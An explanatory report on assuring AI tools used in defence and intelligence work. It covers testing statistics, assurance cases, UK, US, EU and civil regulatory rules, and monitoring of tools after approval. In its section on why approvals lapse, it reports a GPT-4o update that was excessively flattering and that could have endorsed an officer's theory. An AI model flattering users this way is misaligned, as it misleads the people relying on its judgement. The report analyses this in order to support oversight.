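Experience in service is the most realistic evidence, but gathering it is acceptable only where early failures do little harm. For example, a tool could spend its first year sorting the reading pile. The desk has to count uses as well as failures, because five errors could mean an excellent tool or a terrible one, depending on how often it was used. Pan and colleagues complain that accounts of AI incidents rarely include how much the system was used.

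If the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini think the people responsible have only a few honest choices: reject the system, accept it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement, at least at first. In their view, engineers should not disguise that last choice as a technical finding.

### Whether cheap testing changes the argument

In 1993, running enough tests was often the main obstacle, but it is much less of one now. If assessing a report costs five cents, 300,000 runs cost $15,000, and a provider with enough computers could finish them in a day. Another model can write the test reports, and a third can mark the answers.

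Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this in 2011, when faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. They accepted that the limits had moved, but pointed out that the claim then depends on whether the simulation and the marking are trustworthy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model writing the tests has left out a kind of deception that opponents use. That doubt is still 1% after 3,000 clean tests, or after 300,000. People could check the marking, but 300,000 reports at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 working years.

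Cheap testing can provide strong evidence of reliability when ordinary software can mark the answers. For example, a program can check whether every report the tool cites exists and contains the words it quotes. Passing 300,000 such tests on realistic questions would be good evidence that the tool very rarely invents citations. Spending the same amount on testing how well the tool judges a militia's intentions would provide very little evidence, because nobody has 300,000 cases in which they know what the militia intended.

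## Approval, updates and monitoring in use

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough to justify using the tool. Other people will need to understand the reasons later, especially if the tool or the reports change. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and military aviation set out such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

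An assurance case starts with a claim. The argument breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. Bloomfield and Rushby's version, Assurance 2.0, also keeps a record of doubts. Anyone can raise a doubt about any part of the case, and the case isn't finished until somebody has answered every doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. The answered doubts stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the team dealt with it.

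### A case for the embassy desk

The embassy desk's main claim could be that its whole arrangement will wrongly file at most 1 in 400 reports of real attacks, as long as the reports meet its conditions for using the tool. The argument is the earlier calculation, in which translation, search and the model together mishandle at most 2.5% of these reports and an analyst catches nine in ten of the mistakes. The case below uses invented evidence.

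| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Translation ruins at most 1% of attack reports | A second translator found no serious error in 300 old reports | The old reports were in formal language, but informants use slang |
| The search misses a vital document for at most 1% | No misses in 300 trial searches | The testers knew which documents existed |
| The model wrongly files at most 0.5% | No failures on 598 attack reports | Only 60 describe real attacks, and testers wrote the rest |
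| The analyst catches 90% of these mistakes | She caught 216 of 240 planted errors | She reads the same translation as the tool |

Most people would probably call the claim about the model the weakest. If the desk ignores the reports that testers wrote, the 60 real reports support only an upper limit of about 4.9% on the model's failure rate. The whole arrangement could then miss 1 attack report in 145.

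The claim about the analyst is even weaker. If a bad translation hides the attack from her too, she catches none of the 1% of reports that translation ruins. She catches nine in ten of the other mistakes, so the arrangement misses 1.15% of attack reports, or 1 in 87. At four such reports a year, that is one missed attack about every 22 years instead of every 100. Even a perfect model would only improve the figure to 1 in 91. The planted errors can't show whether bad translations hide attacks from her, because the desk planted them in reports with good translations.

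The desk would therefore gain more from giving the analyst her own translation than from buying a better model. The desk might not have noticed this from four separate test results that each looked fine.

### How assurance goes wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways in which AI assurance can fail: it can address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak for the risks it addresses, or fail to explain its claims to the people who rely on them. The embassy case could fail in all three ways. It doesn't cover armed guards acting on a harmless report, it depends on tests that may not resemble real attacks, and a new officer may hear that the tool is "approved" without hearing about the conditions. For the last problem, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a short statement for users that explains why the system is safe, where to use it and how.

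They also separate what somebody measured from what the desk wants to know. Getting from a measurement like "no failures on 598 reports" to a useful claim like "the model misses fewer than 1 in 200 real attack reports" takes a reason to think that the test reports are like real ones. They think these reasons are mostly missing for AI. Evidence can also support the opposite of the claim. If analysts agree with the tool 99% of the time, the tool may be very accurate, or the analysts may have stopped checking it.

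They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. The best-known military example is the RAF's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

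Generative AI could make this worse by writing the case. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Rob Alexander (2026), a senior lecturer at the University of York, warns against judging such work by its documents. Alexander argues that the value of a hazard analysis lies in what people discover while doing it, and that nobody can tell from the finished list how well that went. Bloomfield and Rushby are keener on automation and think language models can help a lot with turning claims into formal logic. Both views seem compatible with using a model to check the wording or suggest extra doubts after the team has looked for the hazards itself.

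Alexander sees little need for formal process when the risk is low and people can easily judge the output, as with clip art. For something like summarising medical investigations, he expects users to foresee failures, build a wider system to catch them and monitor it. That can take as much work as developing custom software, and a promising prototype may still prove unusable. He would let generative AI directly control safety-critical behaviour, such as medical treatment, only after extensive research and work on standards. These are the opinions of one lecturer, who works at a university centre that specialises in the safety of such systems.

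### What the UK Ministry of Defence requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, uses "dependability" in much the classical sense but gives no scale or target failure rate. It requires the confidence a team has built up in a system to match how heavily people rely on it. The directive uses "must" for compulsory rules and "should" for recommended practice, a difference that is important for judgement tools.

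| Situation | Rule in JSP 936 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to produce a document or image | Say so clearly | Must |
| Before use | Set performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with confidence that fits the risk | Must |
| After an update | Test both old and new behaviour | Must |
| During use | Monitor the AI's performance and its operating conditions | Must |
| The AI gives an operator advice | Identify other sources of information | Should |
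| The AI supports an important or risky decision | Have a subject expert check the output | Should |

The directive recommends an expert check but does not require one, though this would have helped most in the case of the Chinese ship. It also exempts common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk, although users remain responsible for checking it. The exemption is sensible for meeting notes, but Copilot also produced the invented West Ham match, and whoever typed the question may not have thought of it as risky.

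Humans stay responsible throughout, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) says the blame for an AI system's behaviour doesn't fall on its operator alone. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable assurance is in place. The board of each part sends an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials. When a system moves from developers to a fighting unit, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risk.

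The level of approval depends on a risk rating that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation that wants the system. Novel or contentious uses and uses in weapons get special attention.

The rating uses the residual risk, which is what remains if every control works as intended, so it can be too low if a control works less well than assumed. Suppose a tool's risk would be critical without review but moderate with a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten. A team that assumes such a reviewer can get approval inside its own organisation. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the officials who should have decided will never have seen the proposal. Calculating the rating from the reviewer's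 measured catch rate would be safer.

The ministry described the directive as in many ways an aiming point, because much of the supporting guidance didn't exist yet. A year later, MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) called progress "formative". All 17 organisations it lists, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker, had named a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Every organisation reported a shortage of qualified people, which was the biggest problem. Some also wanted more consistent contract terms with suppliers.

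The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves. Their report gives no count of the systems that the ministry assessed, rejected or withdrew, so it is hard to know whether the rules have stopped any system. It does show that the structure exists, and an accident investigator would at least know whom to ask.

### The American case for speed

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has put more weight on speed. Its AI strategy of 9 January aims to accelerate what it calls American military AI dominance (Department of War, 2026). The strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute.

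The reasoning is that delay can cost lives too. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that he also thinks the department has used too little AI. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy has since adopted the strategy's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

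War on the Rocks reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update their models every few weeks or months. By the time officials approve a model, the supplier may have replaced it twice. Slow approval may also lead analysts to use whatever chatbot they can reach, without any controls. In the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, the US military used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to help produce about 1,000 targets. A commander facing an opponent that works at this pace would not want to wait a year for officials to approve a model.

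The commentary's main complaint is that the department can't test what it adopts. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the independent operational test office roughly in half. The department relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. In the latest public test of Maven, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has caught up. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for standard testing methods and made assurance one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

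The commentary supports faster adoption and argues that good testing would help, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. The evidence on automation bias suggests that people can also rely on tools too much, and the ship incident shows the harm this can cause.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a bad approval could do before anyone noticed, and whether recovery would be possible. Speed should clearly take priority for a tool that drafts supply orders, because a clerk will notice a wrong order and can cancel it, but it is a poor basis for approving a tool that tells guards whom to stop. The 30-day rule needn't apply to both tools in the same way. The department could put a new model on its portal within 30 days and still approve each high-consequence use separately. If it kept a secret set of test cases ready, rerunning them on a new model might take an afternoon.

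The British have stricter rules on paper, but both countries are short of people who can carry out the tests.

### Nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Civil regulators have mostly extended their existing methods to AI. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They ask developers to build on existing nuclear safety standards and to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much the AI can do without a person. A system that searches old maintenance documents ranks low on both measures, while one that moves control rods would rank high.

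Aviation regulators put more emphasis on keeping the model fixed. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on detailed guidance for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. The proposal builds on earlier guidance for models that developers freeze before approval and that don't learn in service. The agency had mainly conventional machine learning in mind, such as software that recognises a runway, so the guidance is much less suited to a language model that takes questions on any subject.

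Medical regulators have gone furthest in planning for change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, described in guidance reissued in August 2025. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what new risks each could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This suits a fast-moving technology better than freezing the model would. But a manufacturer that relies on a language model run by another company will struggle to list changes it doesn't control.

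Some software that advises doctors is exempt from this process. Under US law, it can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis of its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption depends on doctors' review to catch errors, but earlier experiments suggest it will often miss them. The FDA has been slower with generative AI that treats patients directly. It had not authorised any such devices for mental health when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

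### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some tools for police, border control and the courts. A tool that assesses the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation would normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must resist attempts to manipulate it, for example by poisoning its training data. The Act doesn't say what accuracy is appropriate, so a buyer still has to work out a tolerable failure rate. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using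 the system must choose competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if the organisation thinks it poses a serious risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws cover.

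The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU governments wanted to keep control of their own security. They can still impose similar duties themselves. A police force will have to meet the Act's standards for a tool that weighs an informant's statement in a criminal case, while an intelligence service could use the same tool to decide whether to warn an embassy without meeting any of them. If the service later passes the tool to the police for criminal cases, the exclusion will no longer cover the tool.

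### Why an approval lapses

An approval covers the model, prompt, tools and workflow that were tested. Pan and colleagues argue that changing any of these can invalidate earlier evidence, so users have to document each change and retest whatever it affects.

Suppliers often update a model to improve it, and most users probably benefit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that its tests before release had looked good. An officer who asked that version whether his theory about a militia made sense might have got a much more favourable answer than he would have the week before, with no sign that the model had changed.

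An update can do damage even when it makes a tool more accurate. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 test reports wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, but the old version got 25 of those 40 right. If the desk has taught its clerk to recognise the old errors and send them to analysts, the clerk may miss all 25 new ones, and the desk could easily end up with more undetected errors than before.

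Customers make some changes themselves. An officer may add a sentence to the prompt, or a librarian may connect a new archive to the search. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that when the Pentagon added two suppliers to its portal in August, users could switch models themselves. Evidence about Gemini is of very little use in estimating how often Grok would miss an attack.

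An approval can also become outdated when the tool itself has not changed. A war may start, informants may begin writing in another dialect, or an opponent may learn what the tool misses. Such changes are called drift, and the desk can detect some of them without knowing whether the tool's answers were right. For example, if 5% of reports were in one dialect when the desk approved the tool and 20% are now, the old test results no longer show how well it handles the current mix.

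### Keeping control of the tool

The embassy desk's first control is to fix the version of the tool. It records the exact model, prompt, settings and document collection, and requires a record of any change. However, keeping the same version also keeps its security weaknesses and gives an opponent longer to study it. The desk should therefore plan to update the tool at times it chooses.

Before each update, the desk reruns its tests on the old and new versions and compares the results report by report. An analyst then reads every report that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A small change to the prompt needs the same comparison, though perhaps on fewer reports.

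To detect unannounced changes, the desk can send the tool 50 known attack reports every morning. If a new version mishandles one such report in 20, it has a 92% chance of mishandling at least one of the 50 on the first day. The desk has to replace these reports from time to time, in case the supplier stores them and trains a later model on them.

The desk also needs to audit its daily work. Suppose the tool normally makes citation errors in 2% of its reports, and an analyst checks 100 random reports a month. If the desk suspends the tool whenever she finds six or more reports with errors, it will suspend it needlessly only about once every five years. If the error rate triples, she has a 56% chance of finding that many each month, so the desk should notice within two months on average. Suspending the tool at five would catch the change sooner but cause a needless suspension about every 20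 months.

Staff should agree on these limits before anything goes wrong, because busy people tend to find reasons to carry on. Pan and colleagues suggest that the response should grow with the severity of the problem.

| What happens | What the desk does |
|---|---|
| The share of reports in a rare dialect doubles | Sends those reports to analysts and tests the tool on more of them |
| One of the 50 morning reports gets a new answer | Runs it again, and stops using the tool's "file" marks if the change persists |
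| An audit of 100 reports finds six errors | Suspends the tool until engineers find the cause |
| The tool files a report of a real attack | Suspends it at once and has analysts reread everything it filed recently |

One person on each shift needs the authority to suspend the tool without asking the manager who bought it. The MOD requires its staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits.

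Each failure should also produce an incident report, even if an analyst caught it in time. The report should record the tool's version, the evidence it was given, what the reviewer did and how many cases the tool had handled since the last failure.

Even when a desk counts its cases, a trend in failures can mislead, and two months with few failures may not mean the system has improved. Pan and colleagues looked at how often test drivers or software took self-driving cars out of autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For Waymo, the rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and a standard calculation gave weak evidence that this was a real improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that calculation assumes, and correcting for this made the trend indistinguishable from no change.

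The last control is a rehearsed way of working without the tool. For example, the desk could switch it off for one day a month without warning. Reading all the reports properly takes two analysts. If the desk has cut its staff to one because the tool saves so much time, it can't suspend the tool and still do that, even if its rules allow it. A rehearsal would reveal the shortage before the desk had to suspend the tool for real.

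### What customers can't get from suppliers

Several of these controls depend on the supplier. Many agencies rent a closed model, which they can't inspect and which runs on the supplier's computers.

| What the desk needs | Why | What it can often get |
|---|---|---|
| A version that stays the same | Test results apply only to that version | A dated version, until the supplier retires it |
| Notice of every change, including to safety filters | A filter can block a report that mentions a bomb | Notice of new models, but less about small changes |
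| The origin of the training data | To know whether the model has seen the test cases or poisoned text | A general description |
| Failures that other customers found | The same fault may affect the desk | Only what the supplier publishes |
| A right to test the model and publish the results | The supplier's own tests may not fit the desk's work | Whatever the contract allows |

The MOD requires the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. It also requires teams to document where all the training and test data came from. Teams probably can't do this for a large commercial language model, because developers collect text from much of the internet and treat the details as trade secrets. The directive lets teams adapt rules they can't meet if they assess the extra risk. This is realistic, but teams may then relax the rule on training data in just the cases where outsiders know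 least about the model.

EU law helps a little by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models to give firms that build on them information about the models' abilities and limits, and to publish a summary of the training content. A desk can use the summary to spot broad gaps, such as a language with very little text, but not to check whether the model was trained on accounts of the bombing in the desk's test set.

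Suppliers have some fair reasons to withhold information. Details of a safety filter would help people get round it, and no company could give every customer's auditors free access to its systems. An agency could partly address these concerns by having a few cleared inspectors examine a model on behalf of all government customers. The supplier would then answer questions once, and a small desk would get evidence it could not obtain alone.

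A customer can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits the company wanted to keep on the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. War on the Rocks reports that by 1 May the department had gone from one authorised supplier to eight on its most secret networks. Having several suppliers protects against a dispute with one of them, but a desk can switch quickly only if it already has test results for the second model.

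An agency can avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model, one whose numerical weights the developer has published, on its own computers. Nobody can then change or withdraw the model without the agency's knowledge. But the agency has to arrange its own security fixes, and it may still know very little about the training data. The strongest open models also tend to score below the strongest closed ones. A desk that needs to know exactly what it tested may have good reason to accept these drawbacks.

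If neither kind of model comes with enough evidence, and the gaps in assurance leave too much risk, the MOD forbids its staff to adopt AI.
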